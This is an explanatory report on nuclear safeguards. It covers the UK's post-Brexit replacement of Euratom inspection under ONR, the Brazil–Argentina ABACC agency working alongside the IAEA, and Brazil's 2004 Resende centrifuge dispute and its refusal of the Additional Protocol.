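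The government also had to put some of Euratom's informal practices into law. Schools and hospitals with small amounts of nuclear material had stayed outside the European system by informal agreement. Under the new regulations, a school is exempt if it has no plutonium or enriched uranium and less than 0.01 effective kilograms of nuclear material, equivalent to 100 kg of natural uranium. Hospitals have no automatic exemption and may need to apply for lighter reporting. *Nuclear Safeguards Regulations* (2018), an assessment by BEIS, the business department at the time, assumed that staff at up to 8,900 schools and hospitals would have to read the regulations to find out whether and how the rules applied to them.

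### Euratom's standard or the IAEA's?

The government considered whether the new system should match Euratom's standard or meet only the IAEA's requirements, which would mean fewer and less intensive inspections. Mina Golshan, who led the project at ONR, told MPs in October 2017 that meeting the IAEA's requirements would take 10 to 12 more inspectors and matching Euratom's standard about 20.

The government chose a higher standard than the IAEA required. In *Nuclear Safeguards Bill introduced today* (2017), the UK government promised safeguards "to existing European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom) standards". It later promised a system "equivalent in effectiveness and coverage", with more inspections than the IAEA normally expects and checks at additional plants. BEIS acknowledged that meeting only the IAEA's requirements would be cheaper, but thought it might look as if Britain was weakening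 its commitment to non-proliferation.

Exceeding the IAEA's minimum requirements was probably the right choice for a country that needed new supply agreements quickly. The IAEA requires little from a nuclear-weapon state, so meeting only the minimum would have provided weak assurance about plants that its inspectors rarely or never visit. The extra inspectors also cost little compared with an interruption in fuel supplies.

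But "equivalent" left a lot of room for interpretation. Jonathan Leech, a nuclear lawyer, pointed out that the bill addressed material diverted from civil activities, while the Euratom treaty addresses material diverted from its declared use. Only the Euratom wording would clearly cover a switch from one civil use to another. Leech and his colleagues proposed adding that wording, but in 2018 BEIS still described the purpose of safeguards as keeping civil material out of "military or weapons programmes".

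The new rules are stricter than Euratom's in one respect. Each operator must write and follow an accountancy and control plan, which describes who is responsible for the material and how staff measure and track it. The European Commission recommended this in 2009 but did not require it. BEIS hoped that operators would take more responsibility for their own systems instead of waiting for inspectors to find faults.

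ONR could not be as independent of the British government as Euratom had been. The Commission had threatened to take Britain to court over a pond at Sellafield. ONR can order the site's operator to improve its accounts, but it cannot act for other countries against its own government. This matters most at Sellafield, Dounreay and the old Magnox reactor sites, which the government owns. According to a 2020 forecast, these sites would account for about 60% of the cost of ONR's safeguards work.

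### Inspectors and a computer system

The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) had recruited 13 safeguards officers by the government's first quarterly report to Parliament in 2018, just over half the staff it needed. The Institute for Government, a research organisation, estimated that training a new inspector would take five years, but ONR had less than two.

The UK also needed a computer system, the Safeguards Information Management and Reporting System (SIMRS), to receive operators' accounts, check them and convert them into the IAEA's format. In 2018 a leaked ONR risk register gave its most serious rating, red, to risks involving the system, recruitment, training and funding. When MPs and peers asked about the register, Golshan replied that ONR had met its recruitment targets, had bought the system and would be ready on time, according to World Nuclear News' *UK's post-Brexit nuclear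 plans face scrutiny*.

On 7 January 2019, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) began running the most urgent part of the new regime, the Safeguards Information Management and Reporting System (SIMRS), alongside Euratom's system. ONR used real reports from operators to produce the declarations that the IAEA would need. The UK government (2019) said the trial ended successfully in March, just before the original leaving date.

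ONR planned to meet the IAEA's requirements from spring 2019 and Euratom's higher standard by January 2021. If Britain had left on the original date without a transition period, it would have spent about 21 months below the standard it had promised. Instead, Euratom's inspectors kept working in Britain until the end of 2020, and ONR's recruits could learn by accompanying them. The withdrawal therefore shows that a country with an established nuclear regulator can replace a regional inspectorate in about four years, but it doesn't show that two years would have been enough.

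SIMRS remained a weak point after it started working. In 2022 a French team reviewed the British system at ONR's invitation. It found the legal framework comprehensive and coherent, but recommended that ONR obtain wider rights to the SIMRS source code. Without those rights, ONR would depend on the developer to repair or change the program that produces its reports to the IAEA. ONR had an agreement in principle on wider rights by the end of 2023. The *Office for Nuclear Regulation Corporate Plan 2024 to 2025* still listed a failure to keep SIMRS capable and resilient among ONR's main risks.

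### What it costs

BEIS estimated ONR's cost of preparing for the change at about £28 million between April 2017 and December 2020. It expected the finished system to cost £9.5 million a year, compared with the roughly £8.1 million a year Euratom had been spending on Britain. Britain had contributed only about £4 million a year towards Euratom safeguards through the EU budget, so other members were in effect paying about half the cost of inspecting British plants.

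BEIS's *The Draft Nuclear Safeguards Fees Regulations 20XX* (2020) gave a higher forecast of £123 million over the ten years from April 2022, including inflation and a 20% allowance for officials' tendency to underestimate costs. ONR expected to need 7,242 person-days a year, or about 33 people working 220 days each, which is close to its earlier estimate of 30 to 35 staff.

| Activity | Forecast cost over ten years |
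|---|---|
| Inspecting plants, assessing operators' plans and supporting IAEA inspections | £60 million |
| Checking accounts and preparing reports | £50 million |
| Management | £14 million |

(The rounded figures add up to slightly more than the total.) The paperwork was expected to cost almost as much as the inspections, which suggests that a country leaving a regional system should budget for accountants and software as well as inspectors.

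The government paid for everything until March 2022, and since then ONR has recovered most of the cost from operators. BEIS expected £74 million of the £123 million to come from operators that the government owns, so much of the cost would still fall on the government.

Operators' own costs were also higher than BEIS had forecast. BEIS expected the whole industry to spend £0.5–0.8 million on the transition and up to £0.1 million a year after that. For its *Post Implementation Review 2019 Nuclear Safeguards Regulations* (2023), DESNZ, the energy department that took over the policy, asked operators what they had spent. Most of those who gave a figure reported £400,000 to £900,000 each over two and a half years. A single operator apparently spent about as much as BEIS had expected the whole industry to spend, though the comparison is rough because some figures may include ONR's fees.

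### Results since 2021

ONR took over at 11 p.m. on 31 December 2020 and sent the IAEA its first full set of reports early in 2021. It now sends more than 1,000 a year. ONR said it met all its reporting requirements for 2022 and submitted its reports for 2023, 2024 and 2025 on time. It also checks every accounting report it receives from operators. The next table combines figures from the 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025 editions of ONR's *Safeguards Annual Report*. An "amber" rating means that ONR found gaps and asked the operator to correct them.

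| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ONR inspections | 39 | 32 | 26 | 20 |
| Rated amber | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| ONR assessments of plans and designs | 6 | 6 | 10 | 11 |
| Rated amber | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| IAEA inspections | 25 | 26 | 37 | 31 |
| Material balance areas | 69 | 67 | 67 | 67 |

The low number of amber ratings is encouraging, though ONR decides where to inspect and how to grade what it finds. In 2022 and 2023, the gaps were mostly in operators' procedures, the reliability of their safeguards systems, and the number and skills of their staff. Both control plans that ONR assessed in 2025 received amber ratings.

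The number of ONR inspections fell by almost half in three years. Plant closures probably do not explain the fall, because the number of material balance areas hardly changed. The number of assessments rose, but six of those in 2024 and six in 2025 concerned small users such as universities, and the earlier reports list no assessments of such users. Larger sites therefore received fewer inspections and no more assessments than before. ONR may be doing longer or better-targeted inspections, but its annual reports do not give person-days, so outsiders cannot compare its effort with Euratom's.

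ONR's inspections also seem to differ in kind from Euratom's. Its inspectors compare an operator's records with its reports, check that staff take inventories properly, test whether the plant matches its design description, and examine measurement and data systems. ONR's descriptions of this work do not mention independent measurements of nuclear material by its inspectors, whereas Euratom's inspectors checked the physical stock as well as the accounts. If ONR takes few measurements of its own, the British system is closer to the old level I than to the continuous verification of level II.

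IAEA inspectors can make independent measurements, but the IAEA has selected only four facilities on two sites for inspection. It has agreed to add a plutonium store at Sellafield when a new plant for repackaging and treating the plutonium starts up at the site, which ONR expects in 2028. The addition is meant to keep the present quantity of separated plutonium under IAEA safeguards as workers move it out of its existing stores.

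The IAEA has told ONR that it is satisfied with Britain's performance, but one problem has lasted since at least 2023. Inspectors found that records at the Capenhurst enrichment site differed from the reports ONR had sent to the IAEA. ONR says the differences arise because British rules and the IAEA agreement require different kinds of report, and it has to convert one into the other. The explanation is plausible and the differences are probably harmless, but they make it harder for the IAEA to carry out its most basic check, which is comparing a state's report with the plant's own records. By 2025 ONR was referring to differences at "UK sites" rather than at Capenhurst alone.

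Some British deadlines also did not match the IAEA's. British rules let an operator give ONR as little as seven days' notice of an export, while the IAEA's model agreement normally requires two weeks. An operator could therefore comply with British law and still cause the UK to notify the IAEA late. DESNZ recommended raising the minimum to 15 days.

DESNZ's review concluded that the regulations had been "broadly successful", but its evidence that they match Euratom is thin. In a questionnaire answered by plant operators and ONR itself, 33% of respondents called the regulations "very successful" in this respect and 55% "moderately successful". There were probably only nine respondents, because all the percentages in the review are close to multiples of one ninth. Two-thirds of respondents also thought the regulations had been very successful in keeping the confidence of the public, industry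 and foreign trading partners, but the questionnaire did not go to any trading partners.

Operators complained most about the control plans, which they said took a lot of work and went further than they had expected. Some thought ONR was inconsistent or asked too much. ONR wanted further changes to the regulations so that it could press operators to maintain their systems and keep enough trained staff. Both sides could be right, since a new inspector might insist on trivial details in a plan while the plant's only experienced accountant is about to retire.

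The government consulted on amendments in 2025, and ONR hoped they would take effect in 2026. DESNZ recommended dropping the separate annual safeguards report, on the grounds that ONR's general reports now cover the subject. Unless those reports include the same figures, it will be harder to tell whether the number of inspections is still falling.

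## How do Brazil and Argentina inspect each other alongside the IAEA?

Brazil and Argentina verify each other's nuclear material through a joint body, the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC). Inspectors from each country check the other's plants. The IAEA inspects the same plants, often on the same day, and reaches its own conclusions.

### From presidential visits to a treaty

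Brazil and Argentina began nuclear work in the 1950s and refused to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which they considered unfair to states without nuclear weapons. *ABACC, un ejemplo de integración y transparencia* (Oliveira and Do Canto, 2014) traces the need for a common control system to that refusal. IAEA inspectors had access to particular plants and materials under item-specific agreements. But each country was developing its own method of enriching uranium outside those agreements, and neither could be sure that the other wanted the uranium only for fuel.

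The military governments of Brazil and Argentina signed a nuclear cooperation agreement in 1980. In November 1983 Argentina sent Brazil a note about its progress in enrichment. In 1985 the two countries' civilian presidents, José Sarney of Brazil and Raúl Alfonsín of Argentina, met at Iguazú, on the border, and issued a joint declaration on nuclear policy. A working group of officials met seven times over the next three years. In September 1987 Brazil sent Argentina a similar note about its own progress in enrichment.

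The governments also opened their enrichment plants to each other. According to a chronology by NTI, an American non-profit organisation, a Brazilian delegation visited Argentina's gas diffusion plant at Pilcaniyeu in 1987, and an Argentine delegation visited Brazil's centrifuge plant at Aramar in 1988. Visitors could see each plant's type and rough size, but they could not tell whether any uranium was missing without access to the records, measurements and a right to return.

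The presidents of Brazil and Argentina agreed on a common accounting system in November 1990. Their declaration also began reciprocal inspections and opened talks with the IAEA, according to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International. On 18 July 1991 the two countries signed a bilateral agreement that banned nuclear weapons from their territories and created ABACC. The agreement took effect on 12 December, after both congresses had approved it.

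### Did inspection build trust or follow it?

Historians disagree about whether cooperation between Brazil and Argentina led to ABACC or resulted from it. In *30 years of ABACC*, Marzo, Maceiras and colleagues call the agency the result of "a process of confidence building and cooperation" between the two countries. They work for ABACC, but some independent historians also stress the long negotiations before 1991. Others give the agency more credit, arguing that it turned a rivalry into a partnership and removed much of each country's motive for building a bomb.

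Judging by the dates, trust seems to have come first. Each government had told the other about its enrichment work and let a delegation into its plant before any inspector had a right to enter. But these visits were by invitation, and a new president could have ended them. Since 1991 inspectors have had a legal right of access that doesn't depend on who is in office. Some trust was probably necessary to get inspectors into the plants, and regular inspection then made that trust easier to maintain.

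Neither view explains why the two countries brought in the IAEA so quickly. They signed an agreement with it on 13 December 1991, the day after their own agreement took effect. If they had only wanted to reassure each other, bilateral inspection might have been enough. *Safeguards in Latin American Countries* (Peixoto, 2008) lists several benefits involving other countries, including less international pressure and support for joining the groups of states that control nuclear exports.

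### The common accounting system

ABACC applies the Common System of Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (SCCC). Officials wrote the SCCC in 1990 to match the item-specific agreements, then revised it to fit a comprehensive agreement.

The SCCC has two main documents. An annex to the bilateral agreement contains the basic rules, such as when material enters and leaves the system, and the two countries can change these rules only by amending the agreement. ABACC's governing commission can update the second document, the "General Procedures", which covers operators' records, measurements, reports and inspections. A manual for each plant sets out the details.

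Both countries kept their national authorities. A fuel factory in either country reports to its national authority, which reports to ABACC, which reports to the IAEA. ABACC processed 579 accounting reports in 2024.

A system for two countries can fit its inspections to individual plants more easily than one that must treat every country alike. Marzo, Lee Gonzales and colleagues point out in *Regional Safeguards Arrangements*, a paper from the 1990s, that ABACC is free to choose how small a loss it wants to detect and how quickly. Suppose a store has 300 drums, each holding 1.5 kg of uranium-235 in low-enriched uranium. A thief would have to empty 50 drums to obtain 75 kg, one significant quantity. By the IAEA's sampling formula, inspectors need to check 14 drums for a 90% chance of finding an empty one. To detect half that loss with the same probability, ABACC would need to check 27.

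According to the same paper, ABACC spent 21 person-days a year in the 1990s at an Argentine fuel factory, on one inventory verification and three interim inspections. It spent about 30 at a small Brazilian centrifuge plant, on one inventory verification, five interim inspections and three unannounced ones. The centrifuge plant needed more attention because inspectors had to establish how it was operating as well as how much uranium it held. An operator could otherwise enrich uranium further than declared.

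### A small agency with borrowed inspectors

A four-member commission, with two members from each country, sets ABACC's policy. ABACC's permanent secretariat in Rio de Janeiro has six Argentine and six Brazilian officers, supported by 11 administrative staff. An Argentine and a Brazilian share each technical section, and the two most senior officers swap the posts of secretary and deputy secretary every year.

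None of the inspectors work for ABACC full-time. According to ABACC's *Annual Report 2024* (2025), they have regular jobs in the two countries' nuclear industries. The two governments nominate them, the commission appoints them, and ABACC calls them in for particular missions, during which it treats them as officers of its secretariat.

This gives a small agency access to specialists it could not afford to employ permanently. An engineer who has run an Argentine fuel factory may notice something odd in a Brazilian one that a general inspector would miss. The same engineer may also learn a competitor's industrial secrets. And because the engineer will return to a job in an industry that Brazilians inspect, he or she could be reluctant to report problems.

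The next table gives ABACC's work in 2024.

| Activity | In Argentina | In Brazil | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory verifications | 30 | 18 | 48 |
| Interim and short-notice inspections | 20 | 27 | 47 |
| Unannounced inspections | 2 | 15 | 17 |
| All inspections | 52 | 60 | 112 |
| Visits to check plant designs | 39 | 22 | 61 |
| Inspector-days in the field | 156 | 387 | 543 |

ABACC called on 28 of its 47 Argentine inspectors and 27 of its 53 Brazilian ones. The Argentines, who inspect only in Brazil, averaged about 14 days in the field, and the Brazilians, who inspect only in Argentina, averaged about six. Few can have gained much experience in a year, so training is important. ABACC trained 51 inspectors in 2024. In December 2025 it held a course on Brazil's enrichment plants for six ABACC and six IAEA inspectors, according to ABACC.

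Brazil took so many more days partly because its Angra 2 power station was moving spent fuel from the reactor site's pond to dry storage. Inspectors were there almost continuously from April to September. ABACC says that this campaign increased its field effort by 60% over 2023, which implies that it had used only about 340 inspector-days the year before. (The secretary's introduction to the report gives an increase of nearly 40%, perhaps because it includes preparation and travel.)

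ABACC spent 626 person-days on inspections in 1996 and little more than half as many in 2023. Yet over ABACC's first 30 years, the two countries' uranium stock tripled and their plutonium stock grew fivefold. More cameras, seals and short-notice inspections may have made up for some of the lost inspector time, but ABACC's inspection counts cannot show whether they made up for all of it.

The number of inspections rose slightly to 119 in 2025, at 75 facilities, according to ABACC.

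The 2024 report gives no budget. According to an old NTI figure, the agency spent around $20 million on its first 1,200 or so inspections, which took over 4,400 inspector-days. That is about $17,000 per inspection, or $4,500 per inspector-day, but the total may leave out the borrowed inspectors' salaries.

### The Quadripartite Agreement

The December 1991 agreement is usually called the Quadripartite Agreement because it has four parties: Argentina, Brazil, ABACC and the IAEA. It took effect on 4 March 1994. Argentina joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1995 and Brazil in 1998, and the IAEA accepted that the existing agreement met the treaty's safeguards requirements.

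The *1991 Agreement Between the Republic of Argentina, the Federative Republic of Brazil* (Centre for International Law, 1991) covers "all nuclear material in all nuclear activities", whereas the IAEA's model covers only peaceful activities. The wording fits the two countries' earlier promise to each other to have only peaceful nuclear activities, although special procedures apply to naval fuel.

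Much of the rest follows the model, including the IAEA's duties to measure independently and avoid unnecessary duplication, and the Board of Governors' power to report to the Security Council.

A protocol sets out how the two inspectorates work together. Its rules on central accounts, monthly reports and taking samples from the same containers closely resemble Euratom's. It also provides that:

- each must reach its own independent conclusions;
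- they work jointly wherever feasible, under compatible criteria;
- each examines the design information for a plant;
- ABACC gives the IAEA its reports on all inspections under the agreement.

Euratom's 1973 protocol normally let IAEA inspectors only observe Euratom inspectors, unless the two sides had listed another task in advance. ABACC's protocol has no such rule. Its negotiators may have learned from Euratom's experience, since they finished the protocol in the same year that the IAEA and Euratom concluded that their arrangements wasted effort.

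An agreed estimate still normally limits the IAEA's inspection effort at each plant, as in Europe and Japan, provided ABACC does its share of the work. The IAEA must also treat ABACC as favourably as it treats other regional systems of comparable independence and technical quality.

The agreement includes measures to protect industrial secrets. If Brazil considers the design of a centrifuge hall especially sensitive, it can ask IAEA staff to study the drawings in Brazil or at ABACC's offices rather than send copies to Vienna. The drawings must remain available for the staff to re-examine.

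### An inspection at a Brazilian fuel factory

Before the annual inventory at a Brazilian fuel factory, ABACC might call in two Argentine engineers. They would first go to ABACC's headquarters in Rio, where staff would brief them on the plant's current operations and any unresolved discrepancies. According to Marzo and colleagues, inspectors also receive the last verified inventory, a list of changes since then, a sampling plan, seals, sample bottles and measuring equipment.

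ABACC's inspectors meet the IAEA's inspectors at the factory and are responsible for coordinating the joint inspection. Both teams can audit the operator's ledger with software that ABACC developed. As in a joint inspection in Japan, they then count the items and measure some of them. They also check the operator's measuring equipment.

The inspectors take samples to get the most accurate measurements. Suppose both inspectorates sample a drum of uranium powder that the operator has declared as 4.0% enriched. If one inspectorate's laboratory finds 4.0% and the other's finds 3.6%, they know that they have to look for an error in the sampling or analysis. ABACC uses a network of laboratories in Argentina and Brazil, but the IAEA can send its own samples elsewhere if it wants evidence that neither government could have influenced.

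Uranium hexafluoride is harder to sample because it is a reactive gas at the temperatures plants use to handle it. ABACC has developed a method that captures the gas on alumina pellets, and first used the method in a routine inspection in 2024. ABACC was still working with the IAEA to get the method approved for the IAEA's routine use. Until the IAEA approves it, the two inspectorates cannot fully share this part of the work.

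Before leaving, the inspectors check and replace seals and service the cameras. ABACC used 1,265 seals in 2024 and owned 47 of the 80 surveillance cameras in the two countries. At four power reactors, the equipment sends a signal to ABACC's headquarters showing whether it is working. Staff can repair a broken camera promptly instead of discovering the failure months later, when nobody can account for what happened in a fuel store in the meantime.

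The Argentine inspectors return to Rio to write their report, in which they must give their own judgement of what they found and recommend any further action. The report has to be thorough because the inspectors will soon be back in their regular jobs and someone else may have to follow it up. ABACC's permanent staff then evaluate the results and inform the Brazilian authority. The IAEA also receives the report, but evaluates its own evidence separately.

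If the staff cannot resolve a discrepancy, they may treat it as an anomaly and report it to ABACC's commission. The commission informs the government concerned. If it finds that a country has broken the bilateral agreement, it informs both governments, and the country at fault must correct the violation.

### Early friction over duplicate work

The Quadripartite Agreement added the IAEA as a third inspectorate at plants that a national authority and ABACC already oversaw. Without coordination, a plant might have had to stop production twice within a few months, once for ABACC and once for the IAEA, so that each could count the same drums.

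Within ABACC's system, each national authority had to supervise its own country's operators and also supply inspectors to check the neighbour's. Marzo and colleagues wrote in the 1990s that this double role was new and was the subject of "several discussions and adjustments".

By 1997 ABACC and the IAEA had approved guidelines for coordinating their inspections and sharing the cost of joint activities. They have since agreed on about 40 sets of procedures for using equipment together, and they plan purchases jointly to avoid duplicating equipment such as cameras. For enrichment plants, they developed a joint approach that includes unannounced inspections and wiping surfaces to check for traces of uranium.

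This cooperation probably saves equipment and operators' time more than it saves inspectors' time, because ABACC and IAEA inspectors more often work side by side than follow Europe's "one job, one person" rule.

The formal arrangements took much longer. On 1 January 2008, almost 14 years after the agreement took effect, the parties had still not settled the detailed documents for 26 of 68 installations, 13 in each country, according to figures from Peixoto. Inspections could still go ahead, because the protocol requires ABACC and the IAEA to agree on measures for each plant until its document is ready. But these provisional arrangements leave more open to dispute than a permanent text with an agreed inspection effort.

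The Liaison Committee, which is supposed to resolve these arguments, also met less often than the protocol's minimum of once a year. According to NTI's chronology, the ninth meeting was in June 2003 and the tenth in December 2008. A dispute over IAEA access to Brazil's enrichment plant at Resende took place between those meetings. The committee held its 22nd meeting in September 2024, and ABACC now describes the meetings as annual.

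### Could the two countries collude?

If a Brazilian government secretly took enriched uranium from a declared plant, ABACC's Argentine inspectors would be in a good position to notice. As long as the two countries are rivals, Argentina has a strong reason to report it. But if both governments wanted a weapon, or each had something to hide, they could agree to overlook each other's missing material.

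Euratom has faced the same suspicion, but it began with six members and now has 27. Two governments could keep a secret more easily than that many. Brazil and Argentina also nominate all of ABACC's inspectors and commissioners, so no one from a third country would have to help keep it.

ABACC's defenders can reply that the IAEA doesn't depend on either government's word, because its inspectors make their own measurements and its Board of Governors can act if they cannot. This is a good answer for declared material, as long as the IAEA protects its independence in practice. If Argentine inspectors used ABACC's detector and sent every sample to a Brazilian laboratory, a joint inspection would provide little protection against collusion, even if an IAEA inspector was present throughout.

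Shared cameras pose a similar risk. More than half of those in the two countries belong to ABACC, so the IAEA needs to make sure that nobody has altered the recordings. ABACC's laboratories take part in comparison exercises that the IAEA organises. Good results would show that the laboratories can measure accurately, but not that they would report an inconvenient result honestly.

Unannounced inspections are another weak point, because an Argentine inspector may have to cross a border to join one in Brazil. The inspector's employer might learn of the trip and could warn the plant if the governments were colluding. The protocol partly allows for this by requiring ABACC and the IAEA to coordinate such inspections only "to the extent feasible", which gives the IAEA grounds to go alone if waiting for ABACC would spoil the surprise.

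Independent measurements are much less useful for detecting a secret plant. If the two governments agreed to hide one, the IAEA could correctly verify every drum of declared material and still miss it. Neither country has accepted the Additional Protocol, which would give the IAEA more ways to look for such a plant.

ABACC found no evidence in 2024 that either country had broken the bilateral agreement. It would have reported the same if the two countries had colluded successfully, so outsiders have to rely mainly on the IAEA's findings.

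### ABACC and Euratom compared

| | Euratom | ABACC |
|---|---|---|
| Member states | 27 | 2 |
| Rules for operators | European regulations and decisions apply directly | The SCCC applies largely through national authorities |
| Inspectors | Permanent officials of the European Commission | About 100 people on call, whom the two countries lend |
| What it verifies | Operators use civil material as declared | Nobody diverts material to nuclear explosives |
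| Action against a company | Warning, loss of benefits, administration or removal of material | Reports the problem to the national authority |
| Action against a government | Directive, then the European Court of Justice | Commission informs both governments; the one at fault must correct the breach |

ABACC has a firm legal basis, since the Brazilian and Argentine congresses both approved the bilateral agreement. ABACC's main disadvantage is that it cannot force a company to do anything. When a German factory mislaid three boxes of uranium in 1990, the European Commission sent in administrators who could give orders to the factory's managers. If a Brazilian factory mislaid uranium, ABACC could investigate and report the loss, but the Brazilian authorities would have to discipline the company.

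Relying on the national regulator may be enough for ordinary mistakes, because it knows its operators well and can act without first persuading a foreign court. This works less well if the regulator is weak. It also works less well if the government ordered the diversion, because two of ABACC's four commissioners come from the accused country and might resist a finding against it.

Argentina could still protest publicly or withdraw its cooperation, and the IAEA's Board could act without waiting for ABACC's commission. The Quadripartite Agreement provides for a panel of five arbitrators to settle most disputes. It excludes from arbitration any dispute over a Board finding that the IAEA cannot verify non-diversion, so neither government could use the panel to delay a report to the Security Council.

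## Why does Brazil refuse the Additional Protocol, and what has it let inspectors see?

Brazil lets inspectors verify all the nuclear material it declares, but it has never accepted the Additional Protocol, which gives the IAEA more ways to look for what a state has not declared. The Brazilian government considers the existing inspections sufficient. In 2004 a new enrichment plant at Resende, about 100 km from Rio de Janeiro, led to a dispute over how much inspectors could see even inside a declared plant.

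### The covered centrifuges

A state company was building the plant with centrifuges that the Brazilian navy had designed. A centrifuge spins uranium hexafluoride gas so fast that the slightly lighter uranium-235 gathers near the centre. One machine separates very little, so operators connect many with pipes to form a "cascade".

Slevin's *Brazil Shielding Uranium Facility* reports that IAEA inspectors who visited in early 2004 found walls and draped coverings hiding much of the equipment. In April, Brazil again barred them from seeing many of the centrifuge components. The Arms Control Association's *Brazil Permits Greater IAEA Inspection* reports that inspectors could only look around the outside and monitor uranium arriving and leaving.

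Brazil said it was protecting a commercial secret. Squassoni and Fite's *Brazil as Litmus Test* says the country's centrifuges used two magnetic bearings instead of one. Officials reportedly feared that two hours' notice of an inspection would not give them enough time to cover the sensitive parts. Brazil also had some support in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which says safeguards must avoid "hampering the economic and technological development of the parties", in a clause quoted in NTI's *Brazil's Nuclear Ambitions*. A Brazilian diplomat told Slevin that inspectors did not need to see the machines because the IAEA was free to test the plant's surroundings and the uranium going in and out.

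The IAEA's spokeswoman replied that they did need to, in order to be sure nobody could divert anything. The IAEA made similar requests elsewhere, and the Carnegie Endowment (2004) counted ten other centrifuge plants under IAEA inspection. Diplomats told Slevin that the IAEA also wanted to know where Brazil had obtained its centrifuge technology, because it was investigating Abdul Qadeer Khan, the Pakistani scientist who had sold such technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

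Some critics thought Brazil was really hiding a copied centrifuge design. The Wisconsin Project's *Brazil's Nuclear Puzzle* points to Karl-Heinz Schaab, a former employee of a German centrifuge firm, whom Brazil arrested in 1996. German prosecutors wanted to try him for selling blueprints to Iraq, and the article claims there is evidence that he also helped Brazil. Brazil's science minister insisted that the technology was entirely Brazilian. A copied design would have been embarrassing, but it would be little evidence that anyone was diverting uranium.

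On 19 October three IAEA experts spent a day at Resende to check whether the plant matched the design information Brazil had sent, according to Dawn's *UN experts inspect Brazilian N-plant* (2004). Brazil showed them the pipes and valves but kept other components behind panels. They returned in November, and on the 25th the IAEA's Director General, Mohamed ElBaradei, announced an agreement in principle. He said it would allow "credible inspections" while protecting commercially sensitive information, the Arms Control Association's *Brazil, IAEA Reach Inspection Agreement* (2005) reports.

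Under the apparent terms described by Squassoni and Fite, Brazil could hide the bearings in the plant's first module, which has four cascades, but had to redesign the casings for later modules. The IAEA would add containment and surveillance measures where gas enters and leaves the cascades.

### Checking a plant without seeing its machines

An enrichment plant divides its feed into a product with more uranium-235 and "tails" with less. Both the total uranium and the uranium-235 must balance:

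feed = product + tails

feed × f = product × p + tails × t

Here f, p and t are the fractions of uranium-235 in each stream. Suppose an operator feeds in 10,000 kg of natural uranium, at 0.711%, to make fuel at 4% and tails at 0.25%. The plant should produce 1,229 kg of product and 8,771 kg of tails. Of the 71.1 kg of uranium-235 in the feed, 49.2 kg should be in the product and 21.9 kg in the tails. Inspectors can weigh the cylinders and analyse samples from them. If the operator has removed a large amount of declared uranium, the figures will not balance, even if inspectors cannot see behind the panels.

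Material unaccounted for at Resende was probably not the main danger, though the Wisconsin Project warned that the amount could be considerable. Squassoni and Fite mention an estimate, which Brazil vigorously denied, that the plant could make enough highly enriched uranium for six bombs a year. If each bomb needs one significant quantity, a plant of that size making ordinary fuel would take in about 48 tonnes of natural uranium a year, containing 344 kg of uranium-235. At the 0.2% uncertainty the IAEA expects of enrichment plants, the standard deviation of the material unaccounted for would be about 0.7 kg of uranium-235, while a significant quantity of low-enriched uranium contains 75 kg. Uranium stuck in the pipes of a new plant would add to the error, but would hardly increase it a hundredfold.

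Undeclared feed is a harder problem. If the operator brings in uranium that is not in the accounts, enriches it, and removes both the product and the tails, the declared material will still balance.

A plant could do this fairly quickly. Engineers measure the effort of enrichment in separative work units (SWU):

SWU = product × V(p) + tails × V(t) − feed × V(f), where V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln(x / (1 − x))

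By this formula, making the 1,229 kg of reactor fuel takes about 7,200 units. Making 90% enriched uranium that contains 25 kg of uranium-235 takes about 5,800 units and 5.4 tonnes of natural uranium. The capacity needed to enrich the fuel is therefore more than enough to produce one significant quantity, provided the operator can make the cascades reach 90%.

This is why the pipes and valves mattered more than the bearings. The operator would need somewhere to connect the undeclared cylinders and, to reach 90%, would also have to rearrange the cascades or pass the gas through them several times. An inspector who can follow the pipes can look for an extra connection or a changed layout without learning how the centrifuges work. Cameras can record activity at the declared feed and withdrawal points between visits. Inspectors may also pick up tiny particles by wiping surfaces, and a particle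 enriched to 60% would be hard to explain in a plant that had declared nothing above 4%.

Hiding the machines still makes it harder for inspectors to estimate the plant's capacity and notice alterations. Making inspectors wait while staff put up covers would be worse, since staff could use the time to remove a temporary pipe. The redesign for later modules helped both sides because its casing permanently hides the bearing, which avoids this delay.

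### The argument about precedent

Iran's secret enrichment programme had recently come to light after 18 years, so critics worried that other countries might copy Brazil. James Goodby, a former American nuclear negotiator, told Slevin that the same rules had to apply to friends and adversaries. Lawrence Scheinman of the Center for Nonproliferation Studies thought that if Brazil went ahead, countries like Iran might do the same. Colin Powell, the American secretary of state, denied that the arrangement would give Iran or North Korea any more leverage with the IAEA.

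The critics were partly right, because Brazil went ahead with the plant and won the right to hide some equipment. But a government that cited Resende as a precedent would also have to show inspectors its pipes and accept measures at the feed and withdrawal points. The precedent would have been much worse if the IAEA had accepted Brazil's terms of April 2004. The precedent also applies only to declared plants, and Iran's enrichment programme had been secret.

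### Brazil's reasons for refusing the Protocol

In 2004 Brazil's foreign minister hinted that settling the Resende dispute might lead his country to accept the Additional Protocol, but it did not. At the Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conference in May 2026, Brazil (2026) repeated its "long-standing position" that non-proliferation cannot be separated from disarmament.

Brazil regards the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a bargain in which countries without nuclear weapons accept inspection while those with weapons disarm. Squassoni and Fite write that Brazil joined in 1998 on the assumption that it would not have to accept more safeguards than it already had. In this view, the Protocol adds obligations for the countries that have kept their side of the bargain. But the Protocol also protects countries without nuclear weapons from each other, and Brazil's refusal has not visibly persuaded anyone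 to disarm. The refusal may still have some value as a bargaining chip, because Brazil has few other ways to press the nuclear-weapon states.

Brazil also argues that the treaty requires only a comprehensive safeguards agreement and that Additional Protocols are voluntary. This is legally correct. Other governments answer that the older agreement alone provides too little assurance. *IAEA11月理事会(議題5(e) 海軍原子力推進(ブラジル))ステートメント*, a statement to the IAEA's Board by Japan's Permanent Mission in Vienna, calls the two instruments together "the current verification standard".

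Protecting industrial and naval secrets is probably a bigger reason for Brazil's refusal than its official statements suggest. The navy designed the centrifuges, and the Protocol would require Brazil to declare the workshops that make or assemble them, even workshops that contain no uranium. The Protocol allows "managed access", under which a state can cover sensitive equipment as long as inspectors can still verify what they came to check. Brazil and the IAEA can negotiate such an arrangement, as they did at Resende, but that took months of argument over a single building.

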